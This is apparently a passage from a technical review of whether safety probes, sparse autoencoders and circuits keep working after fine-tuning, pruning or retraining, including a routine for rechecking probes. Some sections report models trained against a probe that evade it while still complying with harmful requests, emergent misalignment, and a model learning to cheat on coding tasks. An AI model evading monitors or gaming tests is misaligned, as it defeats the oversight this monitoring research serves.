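Rechecking every probe at every layer takes time, so Duan used standard machine-learning methods, such as random forests, to try to predict the drop in AUC before testing the updated model. These methods used only information available in advance: the type of update, the concept, the layer, the probe's original scores, and measures of its geometry, such as the distance between the class averages. Duan compared them with lookup tables that predict the average past drop for similar cases.

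The test was how well the predicted drops ranked the real ones, on a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

| What was missing from the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| A whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One concept | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The predictor's lead exceeded 0.05, the margin Duan had set for success, in every case except the test that left out a model. That test is the weakest because there were only two models, so the predictor had only one to learn from. If a developer could recheck only 30% of the cells, choosing them by predicted risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than using the lookup table or choosing at random.

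This kind of prediction is useful for deciding what to check first, but it cannot show that a particular probe still works. Even the lookup tables did fairly well, so a company can get some benefit from just recording how well its probes worked after each past update.

### Repair without labels

Duan repaired the stale probes by realignment. For each model, update and layer, Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a matrix *A* that turns each new activation *h*′ into an estimate of the old one, then applied the old probe to *A* *h*′.

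The probe's weighted sum becomes *w*·(*A* *h*′), which equals (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*h*′. The repair therefore replaces the old weights *w* with *A*ᵀ*w*, and the repaired probe runs as fast as the original. The same matrix *A* can be used to repair every probe at that layer.

This works without labels because the old probe's scores serve as the labels. If researchers fit *A* by least squares, the result is identical to training a new probe to reproduce those scores on the same prompts, so the repaired probe inherits the old one's mistakes.

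Duan tested the repair on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe had lost too little to need it, and realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111. The standard for success was lenient, because a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but the actual recoveries were much better. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the scores far worse.

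A probe with a good AUC after realignment may still be unusable as an alarm, because its false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can be off target. The threshold therefore needs a separate check. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) predicted that after LoRA updates, a fitted map would leave this rate off its target by more than a factor of 1.5, and the prediction held.

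### Heavier updates do not always do more damage

Duan's adapters are small changes compared with full post-training, but probes can still work after full post-training too. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them unchanged to two models derived from each base model: the developer's chat version, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

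These updates rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees. The AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 before the updates and changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

The geometry predicts only small losses at such angles, and the probes lost slightly less than predicted. On the reasoning models, they kept 88% to 98% of the gap that a refitted probe could achieve, compared with the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts. This is probably because only movement along a probe's own weights affects it, so part of the turn has no effect. Directions for irrelevant properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned about as far as the safety direction. The angle between old and new directions is therefore a poor way to tell whether a probe still works, and developers should test the probe itself.

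Tsatsos's results conflict with Duan's less than they seem to. Both studies used XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe requests that share the same alarming words, and Duan used it for the refusal probe, which held up best. Tsatsos also averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, while Duan used those at the last token of a prompt in chat format. Fine-tuning on conversations may change the activations at that last token more, but neither study tested this.

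The false-positive rate rose even where the AUC held steady. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Refitting could also raise a probe's score even when the frozen probe's score had not dropped. On the second collection, the frozen probe for Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.702 on the base model and 0.755 on the chat model, but a probe trained on the chat model scored 0.815.

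Whether a probe or direction still works after an update depends on the concept it represents as well as the size of the update. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that a truth probe trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate on the chat version as a probe trained on the chat version itself. The two probes' accuracies differed by less than 4 percentage points on six datasets. The refusal direction did not carry over. Ablating the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but ablating the base model's direction in the chat model left them at 95%.

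This is consistent with the stability of Duan's refusal probe, because that probe actually detects whether a request is unsafe, which a base model can already represent. Models largely learn to refuse such requests in post-training, so the direction that controls refusal is more likely to change. Probes can also still read knowledge that a chat model refuses to share. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on base models to predict those models' answers to questions that the chat versions refuse. For many attributes, the same probes predicted the chat models' answers when a jailbreak made them respond.

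In larger models, fine-tuning has damaged probes to varying degrees. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents that presented invented facts as true. They then used truth probes from the original models to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, then rose to 0.75 after a second stage of training. On Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 0.84 to 0.82, then to 0.80. The Qwen probe's AUC fell less when the researchers trained the adapter on the base model and then added it to the chat model. It was 0.75 after the first stage and 0.83 after the second.

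Part of the drop in the probe's score on Qwen may come from a change in what the model treats as true, rather than a fault in the probe. When asked whether Harry Potter was real or fictional, the original model gave "real" a 1% probability, and the fine-tuned models gave it 55%. If a model treats fiction as fact, an accurate probe of its beliefs should score worse against labels that describe the real world.

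### Training that continues for longer

Probes can quickly stop working while a model is still training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) reports that, in very small models, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector), fitted on about 7,000 pairs of unlabelled activations, fully restored them in all nine cases tested. However, only three of these cases were later checkpoints of the same model. The other six were pairs of models trained from different random starts.

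The best pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Full recovery also required stretching or mixing the activations along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions. A developer who tried only rotations would have wrongly concluded that half of the information was gone.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, though not always. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training that rewarded it for writing working code. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, and the probe had to use the activations to identify the task paired with the name in the question. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. In a preliminary test by Tsatsos on other models, reinforcement learning barely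 changed the activations, and the probes' AUC moved by at most 0.002. The type of training is therefore a weak guide to whether a probe will keep working.

Some probes still work after the model has had much more training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict how well a model will do on benchmark questions. One type, trained on the Apertus 8B checkpoint at 400,000 pretraining steps, still had an AUC of 0.74 on the final checkpoint, after more than 2.6 million steps. Another type, which adds LoRA weights to the model, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints in a different model family. The LoRA weights were corrections to the model's original weights, which had since changed.

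### Has the concept moved, or is it gone?

When a frozen probe fails, the concept's representation may have moved, or the model may no longer represent the concept in a readable form. Realignment can fix the probe only in the first case.

Researchers usually test whether the information survived an update by refitting the probe on the new activations. In 42 of Duan's cells, refitted probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so nearly all of the information was still there. Successful realignment is further evidence that the information survived, because realignment uses no labels and so cannot learn a new shortcut from them.

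The clearest contrast comes from *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, which includes cases where fitting a new probe did not restore accuracy. In one, the researchers trained a model to bring its activations closer to versions rebuilt from a text description. Freshly trained probes lost accuracy, even though the model predicted text as well as before. In another, they used an extra training objective to keep 64 chosen words easy to read from the activations, then continued training without it. Within 250 steps, the AUCs of fresh probes fell from between 0.98 and 0.99 to between 0.83 and 0.85. After 2,000 steps, they were close to those for a model that had never had the extra objective.

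The reinforcement learning result is harder to classify. The frozen probe lost 0.150 and the refitted one lost 0.072, so refitting recovered about half of the drop. Ravulapalli and Chadha reject the inference that movement of the direction caused that half and lost information caused the rest. A refitted linear probe can also do worse because the information has taken a nonlinear form, or because there are too few examples to find the new direction. Testing a nonlinear probe, other layers and more training data would help to separate these explanations.

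When developers train a model on a probe's own score, the model can learn to lower the score without changing its behaviour. The frozen probe then stops tracking the concept, though a new probe may still find it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a frozen probe satisfied it completely but still complied with many harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful answers became less common, and new linear probes could still detect harmfulness afterwards, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90. A probe used in training should therefore not also serve as the independent check on the result.

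### A maintenance routine

This evidence supports rechecking probes after every change to the weights, with more effort where fine-tuning is involved:

| Change to the model | What to recheck before release |
|---|---|
| Quantization | A sample of probes, including the weakest ones |
| An adapter, merged or separate | Every probe in use, starting with those for narrow concepts, those with low scores, and those whose subject the new training covered |
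| Post-training, reinforcement learning or further pretraining | Every probe, at each checkpoint that people will use |

A separately trained successor needs either new probes or a map between its representations and the old model's. Finding that map is harder than realigning two versions of the same model.

To recheck a probe, the developer needs to have kept the old weights, a labelled test set for each concept, a collection of unlabelled prompts, and a sample of ordinary traffic. The old weights are easy to overlook, but without them (or saved activations from them) nobody can fit the map. The routine then has five steps:

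1. Score the frozen probe on the labelled test set and compare it with its score on the old version. With 150 examples per class, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a test set much smaller than that could miss a drop of 0.05.
2. Run ordinary traffic through the new version and reset the threshold to give the intended false-positive rate. At a target of 1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless requests should produce 10 false alarms, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. With 10,000 requests, the range narrows to between 80 and 120.
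3. If the probe has become worse, realign it using the unlabelled prompts, then repeat the first two steps. The repair needs no labels, but checking it does.
4. If realignment is not enough, refit the probe with labelled examples from the new version.
5. If the refitted probe is also poor, try other layers and a nonlinear probe. Until one of them works, rely on another kind of monitor, such as a classifier that reads the text.

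The unlabelled prompts should resemble the traffic the probe will see and include some examples of the concept. If every prompt is an ordinary request, the prompts provide little information about how the model's representation of harmful requests has moved. For activations with 4,096 entries, an affine map has 4,097 unknown numbers for each entry it predicts, so determining it without extra constraints requires at least 4,097 prompts.

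The labelled test set should contain more than one kind of data. Duan's repaired probes regained their old scores on the kind of prompts they were trained on, but probes often do much worse on new kinds, even when the model has not changed. An update is a good time to add recent cases that the monitor missed, since realignment alone would carry those misses over to the new version.

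## Do features and circuits survive compression and further training?

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes far more compute than training a probe, so developers would like to reuse an SAE when the model changes. An old SAE may still reconstruct the new version's activations even if its features now activate on different texts, no longer fit their labels, or have lost their effect on behaviour. Most tests have measured reconstruction, which is weak evidence of whether any of these three changes has occurred.

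### Base-model SAEs on chat models

In 2024, a group of researchers applied SAEs trained on base models (raw text predictors) to the chat versions of the same models. On Mistral-7B, the result depended on the measure:

| Measured on the chat model | SAE from the base model | SAE from the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Variance explained | 61% | 69% |

To measure loss recovered, researchers replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and check how much the model's prediction loss rises. A score of 100% means the loss doesn't rise, and 0% means it rises as much as it does when the activations are replaced with zeros. The chat model's loss was normally 1.70, and zeros raised it to 10.37. That range is so wide that almost any reasonable SAE scores close to 100%. Both SAEs raised the loss by just under 0.1, and an SAE that raised it by twice as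 much would still have scored about 98%.

Explained variance reflects errors in every direction, whereas the loss reflects only errors that change the model's predictions on the test text. The test text was mostly from the web, so the loss might barely change if an SAE lost information that matters only in conversations. Both SAEs reconstructed the activations less well on a small set of chat responses.

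The SAEs failed on tokens with unusually large activations, so the researchers excluded them. These made up fewer than 1% of tokens, and most were at the start of a text. Training the base model's SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed this problem, while training a new SAE took 800 million. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose chat weights differ unusually widely from its base weights.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on six newer pairs of base and chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The unfamiliar text therefore worsened the SAEs' reconstructions more than the changed weights did.

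### Good reconstruction of a broken model

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. For example, a weight of 0.1 on an input of strength 50 scores 5, and a weight of 1 on an input of strength 2 scores 2, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first.

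Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half of the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. SAEs trained on the original models did about as well on the pruned models as SAEs trained directly on the pruned models.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that an SAE can do well on this test even when the model no longer works. They applied Google's SAE for Gemma 3 1B to pruned versions of the model and also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between:

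| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Unexplained variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.011 | 64 |
| 30% of weights removed, magnitude | 0.024 | 333 |
| 50% removed, Wanda | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| 50% removed, magnitude | 0.077 | over 1,000,000 |

Guessing at random from Gemma 3's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 262,000. The last model does worse than that, yet the SAE still explains 92% of the variance in its activations. Two of the pruned models have the same unexplained variance, although one has about 100 times the perplexity of the other.

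A few very large activation entries probably explain the high reconstruction scores, as in Delisle and Tan's work. Google's SAE left only 1% of the unpruned model's variance unexplained while using about 11 features per token. Borobia and colleagues trained their own SAEs after rescaling every entry to the same variance, and these left 37% unexplained with 64 features. When they trained new SAEs on versions pruned with Wanda, reconstruction improved as the model got worse. At 60% pruning, the unexplained variance had fallen to 24% and perplexity was above 110,000.

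Borobia and colleagues conclude that developers can keep their SAEs after pruning with Wanda, at least at moderate levels. The evidence is weaker than the scores suggest, because nobody would deploy the Gemma 3 model with half its weights removed. On Gemma 2 2B, removing half the weights with Wanda raised the SAE's unexplained variance from 0.267 to 0.373. Llama 3.2 1B kept working better than either Gemma model after pruning, but the researchers had no ready-made SAE to test on it.

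They also matched features between SAEs trained on the model before and after pruning. After Wanda removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 67% of the features had a close match, compared with under 4% for two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. Rarely active features survived best. However, the researchers used one seed as the reference for the comparisons across pruning levels. If both SAEs started from the same random weights, many features may match because they barely moved during training. This would be most likely for rare features, which training adjusts least.

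Features that survived showed no more effect on the model than features that did not, but the test could have missed a real difference. Setting one feature to zero changed the model's predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The procedure also replaced the whole activation with its reconstruction, and the reconstruction error, which was the same for both groups, may account for nearly all of the change.

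### Old features, new occasions

An SAE can reconstruct activations from two versions of a model equally well while using different features for each. The small dictionary from earlier had directions for sport, France and the Tour de France. Suppose the base model's activation for some text is (3, 4) and the chat model's is (4, 0). If the SAE can use only one feature, it represents the first as "Tour de France" and the second as "sport". Both reconstructions are perfect, but anyone monitoring the Tour de France feature would see it disappear in the chat model.

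Galichin and colleagues call such changes feature drift. They looked at tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of tokens at the median. Of the features active in either version on such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. Some of this difference may have little to do with fine-tuning, since just adding an adjective can switch off many of a noun's features.

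The case study of refusal is more convincing because it includes interventions. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found the 64 base-SAE features whose activity rose most on harmful requests. They combined these features' directions to approximate the refusal direction, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with it. Combining 64 random directions would typically reach at most about 0.17 in a space of this size. Ablating the combined direction reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests.

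When they selected 64 features the same way from the base model's activity, ablating those features left about 70% of answers safe, and adding them caused refusals less than 5% of the time. Only 5 of the 64 features were in both sets. The base model therefore already had directions that could be combined to control refusal, but they became the most active ones on harmful requests only after post-training.

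Fine-tuning could still create new features despite this result. An SAE trained on the base model can describe the chat model only with the features it has already learned, so anything new would end up in the reconstruction error or appear as a mixture of old features. SAEs trained on the chat models did explain more of the variance.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. The average cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed at 0.96 or above, but the average for SAE feature values fell as low as 0.557 after training on 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task.

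These two results are compatible. Two activations of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are still 2.8 apart, which is enough to push many weak features above or below their thresholds. Without a comparison with random changes of the same size, it is hard to know how much of the drop reflects a change in meaning.

Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbed unrelated features, including computer code features in a task without any code. Code features made up 40% of the disturbed features in the late layer for that task, but that was only 4 of 10. Chopra's suggestion that safety training mostly affects early layers is also doubtful. It is based on a count of the directions of change that passed a threshold, but the feature values changed more in the late layer (a similarity of 0.707) than in the early one (0.898).

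### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two versions of a model at once. It reads both versions' activations for the same text and computes a single list of feature values, *z*. Each feature has two directions, which it uses to rebuild the two activations:

*ĥ*_base = *b*_base + *z*₁*d*₁,base + *z*₂*d*₂,base + …

*ĥ*_chat = *b*_chat + *z*₁*d*₁,chat + *z*₂*d*₂,chat + …

If a feature's two directions have similar lengths, both models share the feature. If the length of its base direction is near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers can then start with the chat-only features instead of examining the whole dictionary. This kind of comparison is called model diffing.

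Early crosscoders often classified shared features as new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the sparsity penalty causes this error. The penalty multiplies each feature's value by the combined length of its two directions and adds up the results.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak contribution to zero. With a penalty weight of 1, the best value for a contribution of size *c* is *c* − 0.5, or zero if *c* is below 0.5. Suppose a concept contributes 3 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. The crosscoder represents these as 2.5 and 0, so the concept looks new in the chat model even though the base model already had it.

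In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features. A shared feature with a value of 2 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a value of 2 and one direction of length 1, have a total penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. Because the penalties are equal, they don't favor the shared feature, and the researchers found pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

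They fix this by using the BatchTopK rule, which limits how many features can be active. A split pair then takes up two places where a shared feature takes up one, and no penalty pushes weak directions to zero. They also developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations or in the errors made when reconstructing them. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the standard crosscoder failed this check, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. But a sparsity penalty made ordinary SAEs more consistent across seeds, so one training rule may not be best for everything.

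Minder and colleagues tested whether the features mattered by adding some of them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-specific directions into two halves. Over the first nine tokens of a response, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap between the base and chat predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. The features had recognizable triggers, such as a user stating something false or asking about the model's own emotions. Adding every feature in the crosscoder closed only 78% of the gap over those tokens and 59% over whole responses, so the crosscoder does not capture much of what distinguishes a chat model.

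A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts. If post-training makes existing directions active on harmful requests, as in the refusal experiment, the crosscoder may produce a chat-only feature for harmful requests.

Small, narrow changes are also hard for a crosscoder to capture, because it can reduce its error more by describing what the versions share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences. It found features that could steer the trained-in behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested, compared with four or five for BatchTopK crosscoders. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reserves sections, one for each model and one for what they share.

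### Persona features

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is some of the best evidence that a feature can keep both its meaning and its effect after fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

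Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text:

1. They ran the same SAE on the model before and after fine-tuning, using prompts that drew out the bad behaviour.
2. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much their average activity had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
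3. They steered the model with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. They read the texts on which those ten were most active.

The strongest feature was active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Its direction had the expected effect both before and after fine-tuning. Steering the original GPT-4o along it made the model misaligned, and steering fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The increase in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model they compared from every aligned one.

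The feature's activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still showed 0% misalignment on the test. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The rise at 5% was therefore a sign of bad data, but it is unclear whether those models would have misbehaved in other situations.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case because they already knew about the bad behaviour, could reproduce it easily, and compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning run. Longer post-training might change the activations too much for an old SAE to work. In a partial test without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the 100 features with the largest increases. The researchers did not test whether they could have picked out the harmful features without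 knowing what to look for.

### What a few features can explain

In other comparisons, too, the largest changes were in a small number of features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports this for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They trained one SAE on activations from the base model and all its checkpoints, so that each feature had the same direction in all of them.

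About ten features changed substantially. Most of those that became more active concerned formatting, such as breaks between reasoning steps. When answers counted only if they were in the required format, adding these features' directions to the base model raised its accuracy from 5% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed much less when the researchers ignored the format. The features therefore explain how the model learned to present answers, but explain little of how it solves problems. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy without the format requirement rose from 30% to 40.8%, so results from short training runs may not hold for long ones.

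### Do circuits stay in place?

A behaviour can stay the same while the circuit behind it changes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows a model's subject-verb agreement through training. The model learned agreement early, with a head in layer 15 carrying most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Later, a head in layer 13 took over, and most of the circuit's neurons switched to working with it. Monitoring only the layer 15 head would have missed the circuit the final model uses.

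In 2024, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues similarly reported that different attention heads could take over a role during training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A description of the algorithm may therefore stay accurate for longer than a list of its components.

Fine-tuning often builds on circuits the model already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reviews several examples. In a 2024 example, fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities. In another, training on human preferences left a pretrained ability in place but caused the model to bypass it. So an old circuit can survive further training but no longer control the behaviour.

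How much circuits change depends on the training method. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit than models fine-tuned on example answers, when each was at its best on the new task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning roughly halved the size of the circuits needed for a behaviour.

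Individual neurons show less continuity. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares 200-neuron circuits in the base and chat versions of two small models. For refusal, naming capitals and subject-verb agreement, the two versions shared only 8% to 29% of the neurons, although the circuits were concentrated in the same late layers. This overlap is still far above chance, since two random sets of 200 neurons from Llama-3.2-1B would share fewer than one neuron on average.

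Fine-tuning may also have changed less than the low overlap suggests. Circuits made of individual neurons can differ between examples in the same model, so researchers need to know how much the circuits from two searches on one version would overlap. A better test would be to run the base model's circuit in the chat model with everything else removed and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

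### The J-space before and after post-training

Post-training changes when some concepts appear in the J-space, the part of an activation made up of directions for words the model might say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a post-trained Claude model with its base model. In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol and says the pain is gone. At 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the post-trained model's J-space readout included "unsafe" and "WARNING" while the model was still processing the user's message. At 1,000 mg, the readout included "safe". The base model's readout had words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

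The base model could represent similar reactions, but usually did so later. On nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, both models had words such as "sorry" and "grief" at the top of the readout while writing their replies. In the post-trained model, these words also tended to rank high during the user's message. As with SAE features, post-training seems to have changed when the model uses a concept it already had. A monitor that checks the readout only during the user's message could therefore work on the post-trained model but fail on the base model.

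Other changes concern the model's own behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues told the base and post-trained models not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept appeared in both models' readouts, but words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and 17% of the base model's. These words never appeared when the researchers asked the models to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret them as a sign that the model noticed its failure, but they could also be a reaction to the instruction.

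The lens also tracked a harmful change across four checkpoints of a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" almost never appeared in the baseline's readout. They began to appear after training on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks made them more common, and later safety training only partly reduced them.

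### Dictionaries that span pretraining

A crosscoder can cover many checkpoints if each feature has one direction per checkpoint. Some researchers have done this with activations. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the method to the unembedding, which produces the model's word scores, using 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and one OLMo model. In Pythia, the unembedding changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

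Many studies judge when a circuit or ability forms by the words a model prefers. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia 1B wrongly preferred "is" to "are", but applying the final checkpoint's unembedding to the same activation gave "are". In Pythia 6.9B, a linear probe could identify whether the subject was singular or plural almost perfectly at step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. An ability that seems to appear suddenly may therefore have been present in the activations earlier. This is mostly a problem for early checkpoints, because the unembedding later comes to match the activations.

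Even with a shared dictionary, a feature's apparent history, including whether it looks old or new, depends partly on which checkpoints the researchers include. In the main dictionary for Pythia 1B, 24% of features peaked early and then faded. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

### Which parts of a finding last

Reconstruction is the easiest property for an old SAE to preserve, but it is also the weakest reason to trust one. Individual directions often remain useful after fine-tuning. The toxic persona direction steered both versions of GPT-4o, and old directions could reproduce much of the refusal direction in Gemma. But researchers selected these directions because they had an effect, so the results do not show that a typical feature keeps its influence.

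Labels are less reliable than directions after an update because they usually describe the texts that activated a feature in the old version. A feature that has begun to respond to harmful requests may still have a label about something else. A developer can check a label by collecting passages that activate the feature in the new version and testing whether the label still predicts them. The passages should include conversations as well as web text, since post-training changes behaviour most in conversations. If the developer also relies on the feature to control the model, only a steering or ablation test on the new version can show that it still works.

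## Does a finding carry over to a separately trained model?

A successor trained from new random weights is the hardest case, because its coordinates have no fixed relation to the old model's. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. An old probe would therefore barely detect the concept in the successor, even if the successor represents it just as clearly. To reuse the probe, researchers need a map between the two models' activations.

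### Two models that differ by a rotation

Suppose model A's activation is (2, 0) for a text about France and (0, 1) for a text about sport. Model B's activations for the same texts are (0, 2) and (−1, 0). A's probe for France measures the component along (1, 0), so on model B it gives the France text 0 and the sport text −1. But B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, which we can work out from these two texts. If we rotate B's activations back, A's probe works on them. To find the rotation, we need activations from both models on the same texts, but we don't need to know what the texts are about.

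To compare real models, researchers run many texts through both and calculate the rotation that brings the two sets of activations closest together. McCann did this in a May 2026 LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, for nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters, trained from different random starts. In the later layers, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations less accurately than always guessing the average activation. After a single rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

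The post's title overstates this result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that an SAE for a tiny bracket-matching model also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and correlations as the real activations. A rotation could therefore restore good reconstruction by lining up only the main axes of variation. Checking whether the same feature is active on the same tokens is more informative. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's values in two models was at most 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, so the features do match after rotation, but only partly.

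Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Even without any rotation, the directions in different models' SAEs matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. If the models differed by random rotations, the best match among about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions should be below 0.2. The SAEs may match because they started from the same random directions and barely changed during training, in which case the match is no evidence that the models are alike.

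McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors before reusing them, but the post lists the benefit as a prediction. The experiments tested only unrotated vectors, which transferred badly between the Pythia models.

A pure rotation is probably too simple, as the probe repairs in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* suggested. Most other work uses more general linear maps, which can also stretch the activations.

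### Do models converge on the same representations?

A map is useful only if the two models represent similar things. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge towards a shared representation.

Researchers can test this without mapping one model's coordinates onto the other's, by comparing how each model arranges the same prompts. If two models both place prompts about cats near prompts about dogs and far from prompts about tax, they agree on those relations even if their coordinates differ. A measure called CKA compares all such relations at once, and is 1 when the arrangements are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Across 136 pairs of chat models, Armstrong and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.84 in the middle layers, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled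 the prompts. The models agreed less on which prompts were closest to each other. On average, two models shared fewer than four of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours.

The word directions of the Jacobian lens seem to agree less. In *J-space, open models*, Elie compared these directions for 4,096 common tokens and found a CKA of about 0.5 to 0.7 between different models at matching depths. Two separate fits on the same model scored 0.997, so fitting noise does not explain the gap. An AI agent ran most of these experiments, and Elie describes the work as "vibe coded".

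Similar shapes also do not mean that models use information the same way. Armstrong and colleagues cite Usama and Chang (2026), who could decode shared information from each of several models but found that it had little causal influence on the models' predictions.

Comparing lists of SAE features would not answer the question either, because Paulo and Belrose found large differences even between SAEs trained on the same model.

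### Carrying three tools between 11 models

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether tools still work after a move, which is a more direct test than comparing shapes. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tried all 110 combinations of a source model, where they built the tool, and a target model, where they applied it. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and record the activation at the last token, scaled to length one.
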